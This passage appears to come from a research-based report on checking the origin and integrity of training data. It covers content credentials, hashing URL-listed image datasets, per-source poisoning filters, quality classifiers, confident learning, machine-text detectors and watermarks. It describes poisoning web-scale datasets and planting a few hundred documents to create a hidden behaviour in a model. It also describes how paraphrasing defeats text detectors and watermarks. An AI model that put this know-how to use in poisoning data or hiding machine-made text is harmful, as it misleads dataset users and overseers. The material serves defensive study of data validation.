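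Ordinary users can now make these credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* points to Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera, both from 2025. In May 2026 Canon (2026) announced a system that lets news organisations keep the record intact from camera to publication. Video is further behind. The news agency AFP expects to finish a trial in early 2027, according to TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity*.

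Most images in a large collection will still have no credential, which is little evidence of whether they are genuine. Social media platforms often resize or recompress pictures, which breaks or removes the credential. C2PA's solution is to store a copy of the credential elsewhere and find it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a code that stays similar when the picture changes slightly. Because fingerprints can match the wrong picture, C2PA recommends that a person review each match, which is impractical for millions of images. Sony addresses stripped credentials with a checking service, which it opened to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*.

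### Labels that nobody could confirm

In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, put more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces on Kaggle, half of them labelled autistic. Researchers used them to train programs meant to recognise autism. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the collection.

Piosenka had written that the photographs came from "websites devoted to the subject of autism". Nobody had identified the children, so nobody could confirm whether any of them had been diagnosed with autism. Dorothy Bishop, a neuropsychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that she was horrified when she saw how Piosenka had made the collection. Unlike the Kaggle stroke and diabetes data, this collection came with an account of its origin, which anyone could read and which was reason enough to reject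 the data.

Hashes couldn't have corrected the labels, but they might have helped track the copies. Kaggle had removed the collection by May 2022, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted apparent replicas on Kaggle. The publisher Springer Nature searched its own publications and decided to retract 38. *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, adds that the engineering institute IEEE attached warnings to 25 articles, while several papers from other publishers remained available without a retraction.

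Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, outlines a possible safeguard: medical experts would collect a dataset, an outside service would certify it, a registry would store it using blockchain technology, and journals would require a certificate before publishing. The certification is the valuable part, provided that the certifiers can see clinical records, because a blockchain alone would have preserved Piosenka's photographs with their unsupported labels.

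### Web content that changes after listing

Many image collections are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute directly, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. A user may receive a different image from the one the maintainer saw, because websites change and their addresses pass to new owners. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such data sets and found that an outsider could have replaced a small share of the images in each at little expense. They knew of no case in which anyone had poisoned such a data set.

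The remedy is to publish a hash of each image along with its address, and to discard any download that doesn't match its hash. Only two of the ten data sets had hashes, and for each of those two, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six more data sets added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most widely used download program.

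A strict hash check can discard a lot of data. Carlini's group had the original files of a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images, and downloaded the collection again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images that could still be downloaded. Most of these were probably harmless, because resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. If all of them were harmless, the check's false alarm rate would be 62%.

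A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more images, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a picture to pass the check. A validator who can't lose so much data could mark the changed images as untraced and rely on other checks for them.

### A camera that signed a false picture

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA credentials to its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Within weeks the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, suspended its C2PA service and then revoked every certificate issued for it.

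The signature on the pug picture was mathematically valid, but the camera had signed an image it hadn't taken. Nobody had broken the cryptography or stolen a key. Revoking the credentials was the right response, but it also meant that photographers who had used the camera honestly could no longer use them as proof.

Revoking the certificate didn't fully work, either. By default, the checking tools did not look up whether a certificate had been revoked, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack turned that check on, the picture failed, as it should. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic. A "valid" result means little unless the validator knows that the tool checks for revoked certificates.

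Apple (2026) designed a separate system, Reference Image, to be harder to fool. Apple argues that C2PA cameras sign too late, after software has processed the picture, and that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed. In the iPhone 18 Pro, the sensor itself signs the pixels. The phone also gets a signed timestamp from Apple before and after each photograph, and Apple can revoke fraudulent images without identifying the photographer. At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and phones in the EU couldn't take pictures with it, according to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026).

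Software developers quickly pointed out that someone can photograph a false picture on a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). The sensor would then sign a genuine photograph of a false picture. Sony's new service tries to prevent this by checking that the subject was a three-dimensional object, but someone can also stage a scene with real objects.

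Signed photographs can still prevent false alarms. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the human rights group WITNESS began building such tools about fifteen years earlier, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake.

### Testing records from one source together

Even incomplete information about origin can be useful if it shows which records came from the same place. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), used such information to filter training data. They assumed that many devices supply records and an attacker controls some of them.

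The filter groups the records by device. For each group, it trains one classifier on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that group, then tests both on a small set of records known to be genuine. If the classifier trained without the group does better, the filter discards the group. One poisoned record among a thousand barely changes a classifier, so older methods that test records one at a time can easily miss it, but fifty from the same device have a more visible effect when tested together.

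The researchers tried the filter on artificial data with two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Compromised devices sent only poisoned records. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Records per device | Devices compromised | No filter | Records tested singly | Records grouped by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
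| 50 | 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 50 | 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |

Grouping helped most when the attack was severe. With 50 records per device and only 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no filter, probably because discarding one honest device loses 50 good records. In another test, with 100 records per device, the filter stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

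Baracaldo and colleagues also designed a version for people with no trusted records. It splits each device's records at random between training and testing, and removes a device from both halves when judging it. They used a small simulation to show why both removals matter. Removing the poisoned records from the training data moved the classifier's dividing line from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. Yet measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the test records still contained poison. When the same source was removed from the test records too, accuracy rose to 93%. The researchers left a fuller evaluation for later.

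The filter depends on grouping by something the attacker can't fake. Someone who misreports credit card transactions can invent many details but can't choose which account the card company posts them to. For web documents, the site that served the page is a better basis for grouping than the newspaper named at the top.

Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed that the attacker wants to make the classifier less accurate overall. An attacker who plants 250 documents to create one hidden behaviour may leave overall accuracy unchanged, and then the filter has nothing to detect. The filter also has to retrain the classifier for every source. A collection from 26,000 websites would require 26,000 comparisons, which is infeasible for a large language model.

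### What the method of collection predicts

How people assembled a collection is a good guide to what may be wrong with it. Nobody had published definitions of RVL-CDIP's categories, for example, and thousands of its memos ended up labelled as letters. NSA and its partners sort large web collections by how people put them together, and recommend different precautions for each:

| Type of collection | Likely problem | Recommended precaution |
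|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses | The content changes after listing | Publish hashes and discard downloads that don't match |
| Snapshot of a site that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia | The snapshot catches a bad edit before anyone reverses it | Take pages in random order, or delay the release until editors have reviewed recent changes |
| General crawl of the web | Nobody has reviewed the pages, and there is no approved original to compare them with | Accept an item only if it appears on many different websites |

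Carlini and colleagues estimated that a delay of one day instead of five minutes would let English Wikipedia's editors reverse 90% of vandalism in time, up from 50%. The delay would help less on pages that few editors watch, or with false edits that look reasonable.

The agencies also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that a data set is free from "known compromised data". Such a certificate is easy to overvalue, because a supplier who has never looked for false records can honestly sign it.

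For general crawls, their stricter advice is that an organisation that can't examine the data properly should not use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Developers of language models are unlikely to give up crawled text, and for most of it they can record only the address and the date of download. They have to get anything else about a page's origin from the page itself.

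## Using a classifier in place of a reviewer

People would need about 2,170 years of full-time work to read 260 million documents at a minute each, while a simple classifier needs less than a day to score them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ultra-FineWeb* that a machine with 80 ordinary processors can score 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,000 hours, and 260 million web pages of average length contain less than a fiftieth as many tokens.

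But the classifier gets its judgement from examples, so somebody has to supply good examples and then find out how often the classifier is wrong. The work has eight steps:

1. Define the fault so clearly that two people would apply the definition in the same way.
2. Build a reference set of records whose correct class is known.
3. Train the classifier on part of the reference set.
4. Choose a threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a record.
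5. Measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate on reference records that played no part in steps 3 and 4.
6. Run the classifier on the whole data set.
7. Have people review random samples of the flagged records and of the records that passed.
8. Repeat the process when the data change.

Developers of language models have published detailed accounts of similar classifiers, called "quality filters", which they use to choose web pages for training. These filters pick out pages to keep rather than reject, but the steps are the same.

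### Labelling the examples

A vague definition produces unreliable labels. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label web pages, and found in early tests that broad questions about a page's overall quality led to inconsistent answers. It switched to narrower questions, such as whether a page was educational or toxic. "False" is about as vague as "quality", because a false document can have an invented author, a changed date or a wrong figure. A classifier that has learned to recognise one of these may be useless for the others.

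A language model can label the examples used to train a classifier. FineWeb is a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text, and FineWeb-Edu is the part classified as educational. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the developers had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 random pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding up points for separate criteria. They told it to concentrate on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour pages like the abstracts of scientific papers.

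For DCLM, another public collection, nobody judged individual pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that the developers took 200,000 good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For bad examples they used 200,000 random web pages, but *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that a considerable proportion of such pages are well written.

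Wang and colleagues object to using a language model's labels, because they carry the model's biases, and to hand-picking sources, because the choice depends on someone's guess about what will help. For Ultra-FineWeb, they mixed candidate examples into the last stage of training a small language model and kept the ones that improved its test results. Each trial took about 110 hours on one high-end graphics chip, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch.

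A successor, *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), returned to machine labels but used nine scores instead of one. It used GPT-4o to label 500,000 documents and trained a much smaller model to imitate GPT-4o.

| Filter | Source of the labels | Labelled examples | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Scores from Llama 3 70B | 460,000 | 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens (9%) |
| DCLM | The source each text came from | 400,000 | The 10% of documents with the highest scores |
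| Ultra-FineWeb | Sets of texts that improved a trial model | 600,000 | About 1 trillion English tokens, from the same 15 trillion |
| CuraWeb | Scores from GPT-4o | 500,000 | 23.2 billion of 34.2 billion documents (68%) |

Anyone who uses machine labels should have people label some of the same records as a check. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes such a reference set, with several human scores for each document. The scorers agreed with the majority 78.5% of the time, so some of a labelling model's apparent mistakes on such a set will be disagreements between people.

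### How "quality" came to mean what the labeller prefers

DCLM's filter learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words from the 400,000 examples. FineWeb-Edu's filter turns a page into a list of numbers, with similar pages getting similar lists, and calculates a score from the list.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what a filter of DCLM's type is measuring. If it has learned perfectly from equal numbers of good examples and ordinary web pages, the score of a page x is

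score(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x))

where g(x) is how common pages like x are among the good examples and w(x) is how common they are on the web. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 10 in a million of both. Its score is 10/20, or 0.5. Another kind makes up only 2 in a million of the good examples but 0.1 in a million web pages, and its score is 2/2.1, or 0.95. The second kind ranks far higher, although the first is five times as typical of the good examples. The filter rewards whatever sets the good examples apart from the web, and that may have little to do with why somebody chose them.

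DCLM's good examples stand out because they are questions and answers. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's score most, including "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally" and "ELI5", the Reddit forum's abbreviated name. News articles are common on the web but largely absent from the good examples, which *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* suggests as a reason for some of the filter's odd rankings. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that "quality", as such filters measure it, is close to similarity of style or subject. They also found that the filters improve language models mostly by removing noisy pages, not because the remaining pages resemble the good examples.

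FineWeb-Edu defines quality by what Llama 3 scores highly. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked people to rate 100 pages by the criteria in the original instructions. The human ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than those of a newer Llama model. That gap matters when the threshold is 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, but the researchers didn't choose the pages at random, and the gap on ordinary pages could well be smaller. Wang and colleagues add that language models tend to give longer texts higher scores, and pages in FineWeb-Edu are longer on average than those in FineWeb. The filter also favours education and history over business, entertainment and travel.

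The filters can still improve language models, which is their purpose. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57% on a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on FineWeb. Human judgement may be the wrong standard for choosing a filter. DCLM's developers asked 16 students and professors to judge 499 documents, and the filter that agreed with them most produced a worse model than several that agreed with them less. Which data set produces the better model also depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on academic questions, while models trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense.

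A quality filter is a poor test of whether documents are genuine. CuraWeb's nine scores cover writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning. None measures whether a page's claims are true or whether the page comes from the organisation named at the top, so a fluent, well-organised invention could do well on all nine. Adding more scores doesn't change where the standard comes from. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) rates documents on 18 properties because a single score mixes different kinds of quality, but it checks its ratings against those of a commercial language model.

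### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and a person has to choose the threshold for keeping a document. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score 3 or more. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that aoversion with a threshold of 2 is about four times as large, with 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. DCLM's developers compared three thresholds by training a model on the documents each one kept. The average test score was 41.0 for the top 10% of documents, 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%.

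A rule like "keep the top 10%" is weak for validation because it would pass a tenth of the next batch of web pages even if nearly all of them were spam. With a fixed score threshold, the share that passes would drop sharply, and someone would probably notice.

The right threshold depends on whether false reports or missed matches do more harm. Larson and Leach built a program to find near-copies among RVL-CDIP's scanned pages. They judged 1,472 pairs of pages by hand, of which 403 were true matches, and because they wanted to avoid false reports, they adjusted the thresholds until the program made none. It then found 334 of the matches (82.9%). By the rule of three, with 334 reports and no errors, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 0.9%, and possibly a little higher because Larson and Leach chose the thresholds on the same pairs. Someone looking for planted documents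 would normally accept many false reports to avoid misses.

### Measuring the error rates

A classifier can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so only its results on other records are informative. FineWeb-Edu's developers trained on 410,000 of Llama's scores and held back the other 50,000. On those they report an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision (P) and the detection rate (D), which for a quality filter is the share of good pages that it keeps:

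F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

F1 is high only if both P and D are high. If P and D are equal, F1 equals both, so an F1 of 82% could mean that the filter kept 82% of the educational pages and that 82% of the pages it kept were educational.

"Educational" here means that Llama gave the page at least 3 points. The 82% therefore measures how well a small model imitates a large one, and any mistake that both make counts as correct. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) gives the classifier's average F1 over the separate scores as only 0.50, so the classifier often misses Llama's exact score but puts the page on the same side of the threshold as Llama did.

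The developers also used the 50,000 pages to pick the best version of the classifier, so the pages weren't a fully independent test. With so many pages, the effect on the measured error rates is probably tiny, but with a few hundred it could be large. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a Portuguese collection, likewise picked its classifier using the 20,000 pages set aside for testing. It is safer to divide the reference set into three parts: one for training, one for choosing the version and the threshold, and one for measuring the error rates once at the end.

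Copies and near-copies need to be removed before a data set is split into training and test sets. Otherwise, a classifier can get some of the test right from memory. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a copy or near-copy among the training pages.

The rule of three also shows how large the last part has to be. To be 95% confident that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of false records, a validator has to test it on about 300 known false records and see it catch every one. Showing with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 genuine records, none of them flagged. Genuine records are usually easy to find, but 300 examples of a rare kind of forgery may not exist.

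### How much a flag proves

Suppose a data set has N records with a base rate b, and a classifier has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f. The data set contains Nb false records, of which the classifier flags Nbd. It also contains N(1 − b) genuine records, of which it flags N(1 − b)f. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total, and N cancels out:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

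A very good classifier might detect 99% of false documents and wrongly flag only 0.1% of genuine ones. If 250 of 260 million documents are false, it will flag about 247 of them, along with about 260,000 genuine documents. Its precision is therefore about 0.095%, meaning that fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents is false.

The same classifier would have a precision of 99.9% in a test with equal numbers of false and genuine documents. Reference sets often have this balance because it helps with training. The detection and false alarm rates from the test also apply to the real data if the documents are of similar kinds, but the precision has to be recalculated with a realistic base rate.

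A flag by itself is therefore almost no evidence that a document is false, and it does not justify accusing a supplier. Deleting all the flagged documents may be acceptable if losing 0.1% of the genuine ones does no harm, but that would not show that any particular document was false.

The classifier still reduces the number of documents reviewers have to read from 260 million to 260,000, which takes about 4,340 hours, or a little over two person-years instead of 2,170. It also raises the share of false documents from about one in a million in the full set to about one in a thousand among those flagged. At that rate, false documents are still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to matter, so reviewers will probably miss some.

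Raising the threshold cuts the reading further but lets more false documents through. These figures are for an invented classifier with three possible thresholds, used on the same 260 million documents:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Documents flagged | False ones among them | False ones missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 260,000 | 247 | 3 | 4,340 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 26,200 | 225 | 25 | 440 hours |
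| 60% | 0.001% | 2,750 | 150 | 100 | 46 hours |

The bottom row is the best choice for someone who only wants to know whether anybody has planted documents, since 46 hours of reading would turn up plenty of examples. Someone who has to remove nearly all the planted documents needs the top row.

A second classifier can help too. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about 260 genuine documents, along with 245 false ones, so nearly half of the documents flagged by both would be false. In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from the same labels, so the gain will be smaller. A validator can check how often their mistakes overlap by counting the known genuine documents that both flag.

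### Reviewing both piles

Reviewers can easily estimate a classifier's precision by reading a random sample of the records it flags. They also need to sample the records it doesn't flag. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of research on programs that write text, used language models to discard irrelevant papers. The researchers drew 120 of the discarded papers at random and had two people judge each one. Both agreed with the rejection in 117 cases. This is a good result, but with three doubtful cases in a sample of 120, the true share of wrong rejections could still be 6% or 7%.

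Checking what a filter removed can reveal that it discards better data than it keeps. FineWeb's developers once removed duplicates across all their snapshots of the web, which left only 10% of one old snapshot. They trained one model on the pages they had kept and another on the pages they had removed, and the model trained on the removed pages performed better. When they read the text, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting in the kept pages. A classifier can fail in the same way as this deduplication step, and nobody would find out by reading only the records it flags.

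Li and colleagues checked samples of what individual rules in their pipeline removed. One widely used rule, meant to catch garbled text, discards pages on which fewer than 80% of the characters are letters, but this also removes pages full of mathematical formulas. They dropped or relaxed eight such rules and exempted mathematics, science and computer code, and the share of documents that passed the rules rose from 33% to 87%.

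Reviewing a sample of the records that the classifier passed won't reveal rare misses. In the 260-million-document case, the classifier passed two or three false documents, and reviewers would have to read most of the passed documents to have a good chance of finding one.

### Confident learning

The methods so far need a reference set with reliable labels. Confident learning tries to do without one, by finding wrong labels in a data set through a comparison with the predictions of a model trained on those same labels. It works like this:

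1. Divide the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and have it predict the classes in the fifth. Repeat until every record has predictions from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take all the records that carry that label and average the probability that the model gives to the class. This average is the bar for a confident prediction.
3. Count the records that carry one label but clear the bar for another. From these counts, estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
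4. If the estimate is 3% of the labels, flag the 3% of records for which the model most strongly prefers another label to the given one.

Suppose that pages labelled "memo" get an average probability of 0.90 for that class. If the model gives a page labelled "letter" a 0.95 probability of being a memo, the page counts as a suspected memo because 0.95 is above that average. A page with a probability of 0.70 does not count, even though "memo" is its most probable class. Using each class's own average prevents the method from flagging too many records in classes that are generally hard for the model to classify.

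Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the method on ten well-known collections of images, text and sound. They showed each flagged record to five paid workers, except in the two largest collections, where they used a random sample of the flagged records. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, ranging from 15% for a collection of handwritten digits with very few errors to 90% for a collection of sound clips.

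The method flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so the workers had to check only about a ninth of them. They confirmed errors in 2,916, or 5.8% of all the photographs. About half of the 2,916 clearly belonged to the class the method had proposed instead. In the rest, the workers saw both classes or neither, or couldn't agree. The average error rate across the ten collections was at least 3.3%. The true rate must be higher, since nobody checked the records without flags.

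Larson and Leach could measure how many errors confident learning misses, because people had already reviewed every page of RVL-CDIP. In its 40,000 test pages, the reviewers had found 11.8% of labels wrong or uncertain. Confident learning, with predictions from eleven different models, estimated this share at between 2.0% and 6.0%. Between 39.7% and 57.1% of the pages it flagged had wrong labels, much as in Northcutt and colleagues' collections. But the flagged pages included only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

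The method relies on most labels being right and the errors being scattered, so that a model learns the correct rule and its predictions differ from the wrong labels. In RVL-CDIP the errors follow a pattern, with memos labelled as letters in both the training and test pages. A model trained on those labels learned to classify such pages as letters, so its confident predictions matched the wrong labels and the method did not flag them. Among letters, where 30.7% of the labels are wrong, the method caught only 12.3% of the errors. It caught about a third of the errors among résumés and specifications, where fewer than 4% of the labels are wrong.

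For example, hundreds of pages in RVL-CDIP contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and three quarters of them are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified each of the 54 such pages in the test set as an advertisement, including 11 with other labels. Confident learning would have no basis for flagging the 43 pages labelled "advertisement", and if it flagged the other 11, it would propose changing their labels to "advertisement" too.

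Using a better model doesn't help the method find more errors, because the more accurately a model reproduces faulty labels, the less often its predictions differ from them. LayoutLMv3 reproduced the given labels most accurately of the eleven models, and the method found the smallest share of the errors, 10.5%, when it used LayoutLMv3's predictions.

Confident learning is a good way to decide what to read first, but it estimates the number of wrong labels poorly. In RVL-CDIP, a flagged page was three to five times as likely to have a wrong label as a page chosen at random. The best of the eleven automatic estimates of the error rate was almost six percentage points below the true 11.8%. Reading 400 random pages would have given an estimate within about three points of the true rate in 19 samples out of 20.

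### Planted test records and changing data

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses how researchers report on the people who label their data, lists questions with known answers among the standard forms of quality control. Planted records can test a classifier in the same way. Before each run, the validator adds some records known to be false and some known to be genuine, and keeps a private list of their hashes. After the run, the validator counts how many of each the classifier flagged, then uses the list to remove them so that they don't contaminate the data.

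Sampling could not find the two or three false documents hidden among the 260 million that passed, but planted records can show how often the classifier misses such documents. If it flags all of 300 planted documents, its miss rate for documents of that kind is probably below 1%. Planted records also test everything that happens before the classifier sees a record. If a program that extracts text from web pages starts cutting off the last paragraph after an update, or a rule discards a whole file, the number of planted records flagged will fall even though the classifier is as good as before. The planted records should differ from each other, because a step that removes duplicates would otherwise delete all but one. They should also stay out of the training data.

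The weakness of injected false records is that somebody has to make or collect them. They give the detection rate only for the kinds of false record that the validator thought of, and the rate may be far lower for other kinds. They also can't be used to estimate precision, because the validator decided how many to plant.

A drop in the detection rate, or in the share of records that pass, is a sign that the data have changed and the classifier needs new examples. A change of language is an extreme case. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which had learned only from English, did so badly on Portuguese pages that the developers trained their own. Part of the problem was how the classifier represents text. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a version built on a multilingual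 model. Its training examples were all in English, but models trained on the text it selected in 20 other languages were better than models trained on unfiltered text.

Retraining a classifier on its own output saves people labelling work, but the gains can soon stop. When Wang and colleagues did this for Ultra-FineWeb, the second version of the classifier raised the average test score of a model trained on the selected English text from 44.8 to 45.9, and the third lowered it to 45.7. They concluded that the choice of the original examples mattered more than further rounds of retraining. Retraining this way is especially unlikely to help with a new kind of false record, because the classifier will have labelled those records as genuine. People have to find and label some of them first.

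## Judging origin from content when records are missing

Most pages in a web crawl come with only an address and a download date, and most survey answers come with no proof that a person gave them. Determining whether a person or a machine made such a record requires looking for traces in the record itself. A detector is a classifier trained to do this on examples from people and from generators, the programs that produce text or images.

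### What a detector of machine-made text learns

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, built several detectors to identify the source of passages about financial risk. One counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a passage and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. It then learns from examples how strongly each word or pair points to a particular source. Another counts short runs of characters, so it also picks up punctuation habits.

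No single word is good evidence that a machine wrote a passage, but many weak clues together can be. Suppose that ten patterns of wording are each twice as common in machine text as in human text, and that they occur independently. A passage with all ten is then about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely to occur in machine text as in human text. If a new generator produces each pattern only 1.2 times as often as people do, the ratio falls to about 6. Detectors become less reliable in this way as generators change. They are also unreliable on one-sentence survey answers, which have room for only two or three clues.

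Separating machine text from human text was easy in Armstrong's test. The human paragraphs came from annual reports that American companies filed in 2019 or earlier, before chatbots were in common use. A detector that chose between seven language models and "human" classified every human paragraph correctly. A simpler detector of machine text had an AUROC above 0.9999 for every model. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

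Most validators face a harder task than this detector did. The machine texts were summaries and the human ones were extracts, so the detector may partly have learned to tell summaries from extracts. Armstrong limits the result to this comparison. AUROC also doesn't give the false alarm rate at any particular threshold, which matters a great deal when false records are rare.

Working out which model wrote a passage was much less reliable once another model had rewritten it:

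| What happened to the passage | Passages attributed to the right model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Translation into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% |
| Rewriting meant to hide the source | 46.9% |
| Rewriting in the style of company reports | 29.0% |

Random guessing among seven models would be right 14% of the time. The simpler detector could still separate the rewritten passages from the human paragraphs almost perfectly. But the rewriting model had no access to the detector and only one attempt at each passage, so a determined forger could probably do better.

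Training on rewritten passages improved accuracy. A detector trained on all four kinds of rewriting identified the right model more than 99% of the time. When Armstrong left each kind out of the training in turn, accuracy on the omitted kind averaged 95.7%, but it was only 83.4% for the change of style.

Armstrong also allowed a detector to give no answer when it was uncertain which model had written a passage. The detector still attributed 55% of passages rewritten in the style of company reports to a single model, and about three quarters of those attributions were wrong. A detector's confidence is therefore unreliable when the text differs from its training examples.

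A detector should answer "none of these" when text comes from a generator missing from its training examples. Armstrong left out each of the seven models in turn and measured how well the detector recognised its text as unfamiliar. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. In a separate test with five new generators, it was between 0.97 and 0.99. A validator can't know in advance whether the next generator's text will be easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

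### Images, and people as detectors

Image detectors use traces that have little to do with what a picture shows. A camera's sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail. A new generator may leave different patterns, and a website that shrinks or compresses a picture removes some of these traces. A useful test therefore needs pictures from generators that weren't used to train the detector, resized and compressed as a website would.

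People without training are poor at telling generated pictures from real ones. In 2025 Microsoft published results from an online quiz, *Real or Not*, in which about 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgements of pictures and were right 62% of the time. Microsoft reported that its own detector was more than 95% accurate on both real and generated pictures. If 1% of the pictures in a collection are generated and a detector is right exactly 95% of the time on each kind, only 16% of the pictures it flags as generated will actually be generated.

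Untrained readers don't seem to do much better with text. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites an experiment in which people recognised 40.45% of AI-generated texts. Without the false alarm rate, we can't tell whether that is better than guessing.

Experience with language models makes a big difference. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer reported in 2025 that they had asked people who often use these models for writing to judge the origin of 300 articles. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one article, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. Few projects can afford five practised readers for each document, but such a panel is a good way to check a detector on a sample.

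Survey answers give readers less evidence of their origin. Reviewers at the Pew Research Center marked an answer as probable AI if it contained a phrase such as "As an AI …" or if its style was implausibly formal for a person. Anyone can delete such a phrase, and the style rule will sometimes flag answers from people who write formally.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a trace that a generator's maker adds on purpose. One well-known method for text uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary in half before the model chooses each word, then nudges the model towards one half, called green. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can redo the splits and count the green words.

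In ordinary text about half the words are green by chance. If a text has T words and g of them are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected half. For a 200-word text with 140 green words, z is 40/7.07, or 5.7. Ordinary text reaches 140 slightly less than once in 100 million times, so a check of 260 million documents of that length would produce about two false alarms.

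Unlike a detector trained on examples, a watermark has a false alarm rate that can be calculated directly, and the watermark doesn't weaken as the generator's style becomes more human. Rewriting the text does weaken it. If only a quarter of the original word pairs survive, the 200-word text will have about 110 green words, and about one in eleven unwatermarked texts of that length has at least that many. In a 2,000-word text, the same rewriting would leave z at about 4.5, which is still strong evidence of a watermark.

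A digital signature becomes invalid if anybody changes the file at all, whereas a good watermark survives small edits. But a watermark can identify only text from generators whose makers added one. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can leave the watermark out. So a watermark is good evidence that a machine made the record, but its absence is hardly any evidence that a person did.

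### An artificial survey respondent

Researchers have long screened online survey answers with methods simpler than a detector, such as including attention checks (for example, an instruction to select "strongly agree") and looking for answers that contradict each other. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* says that the best practice until recently was to ask people to explain their answers in their own words, because simple programs couldn't do this.

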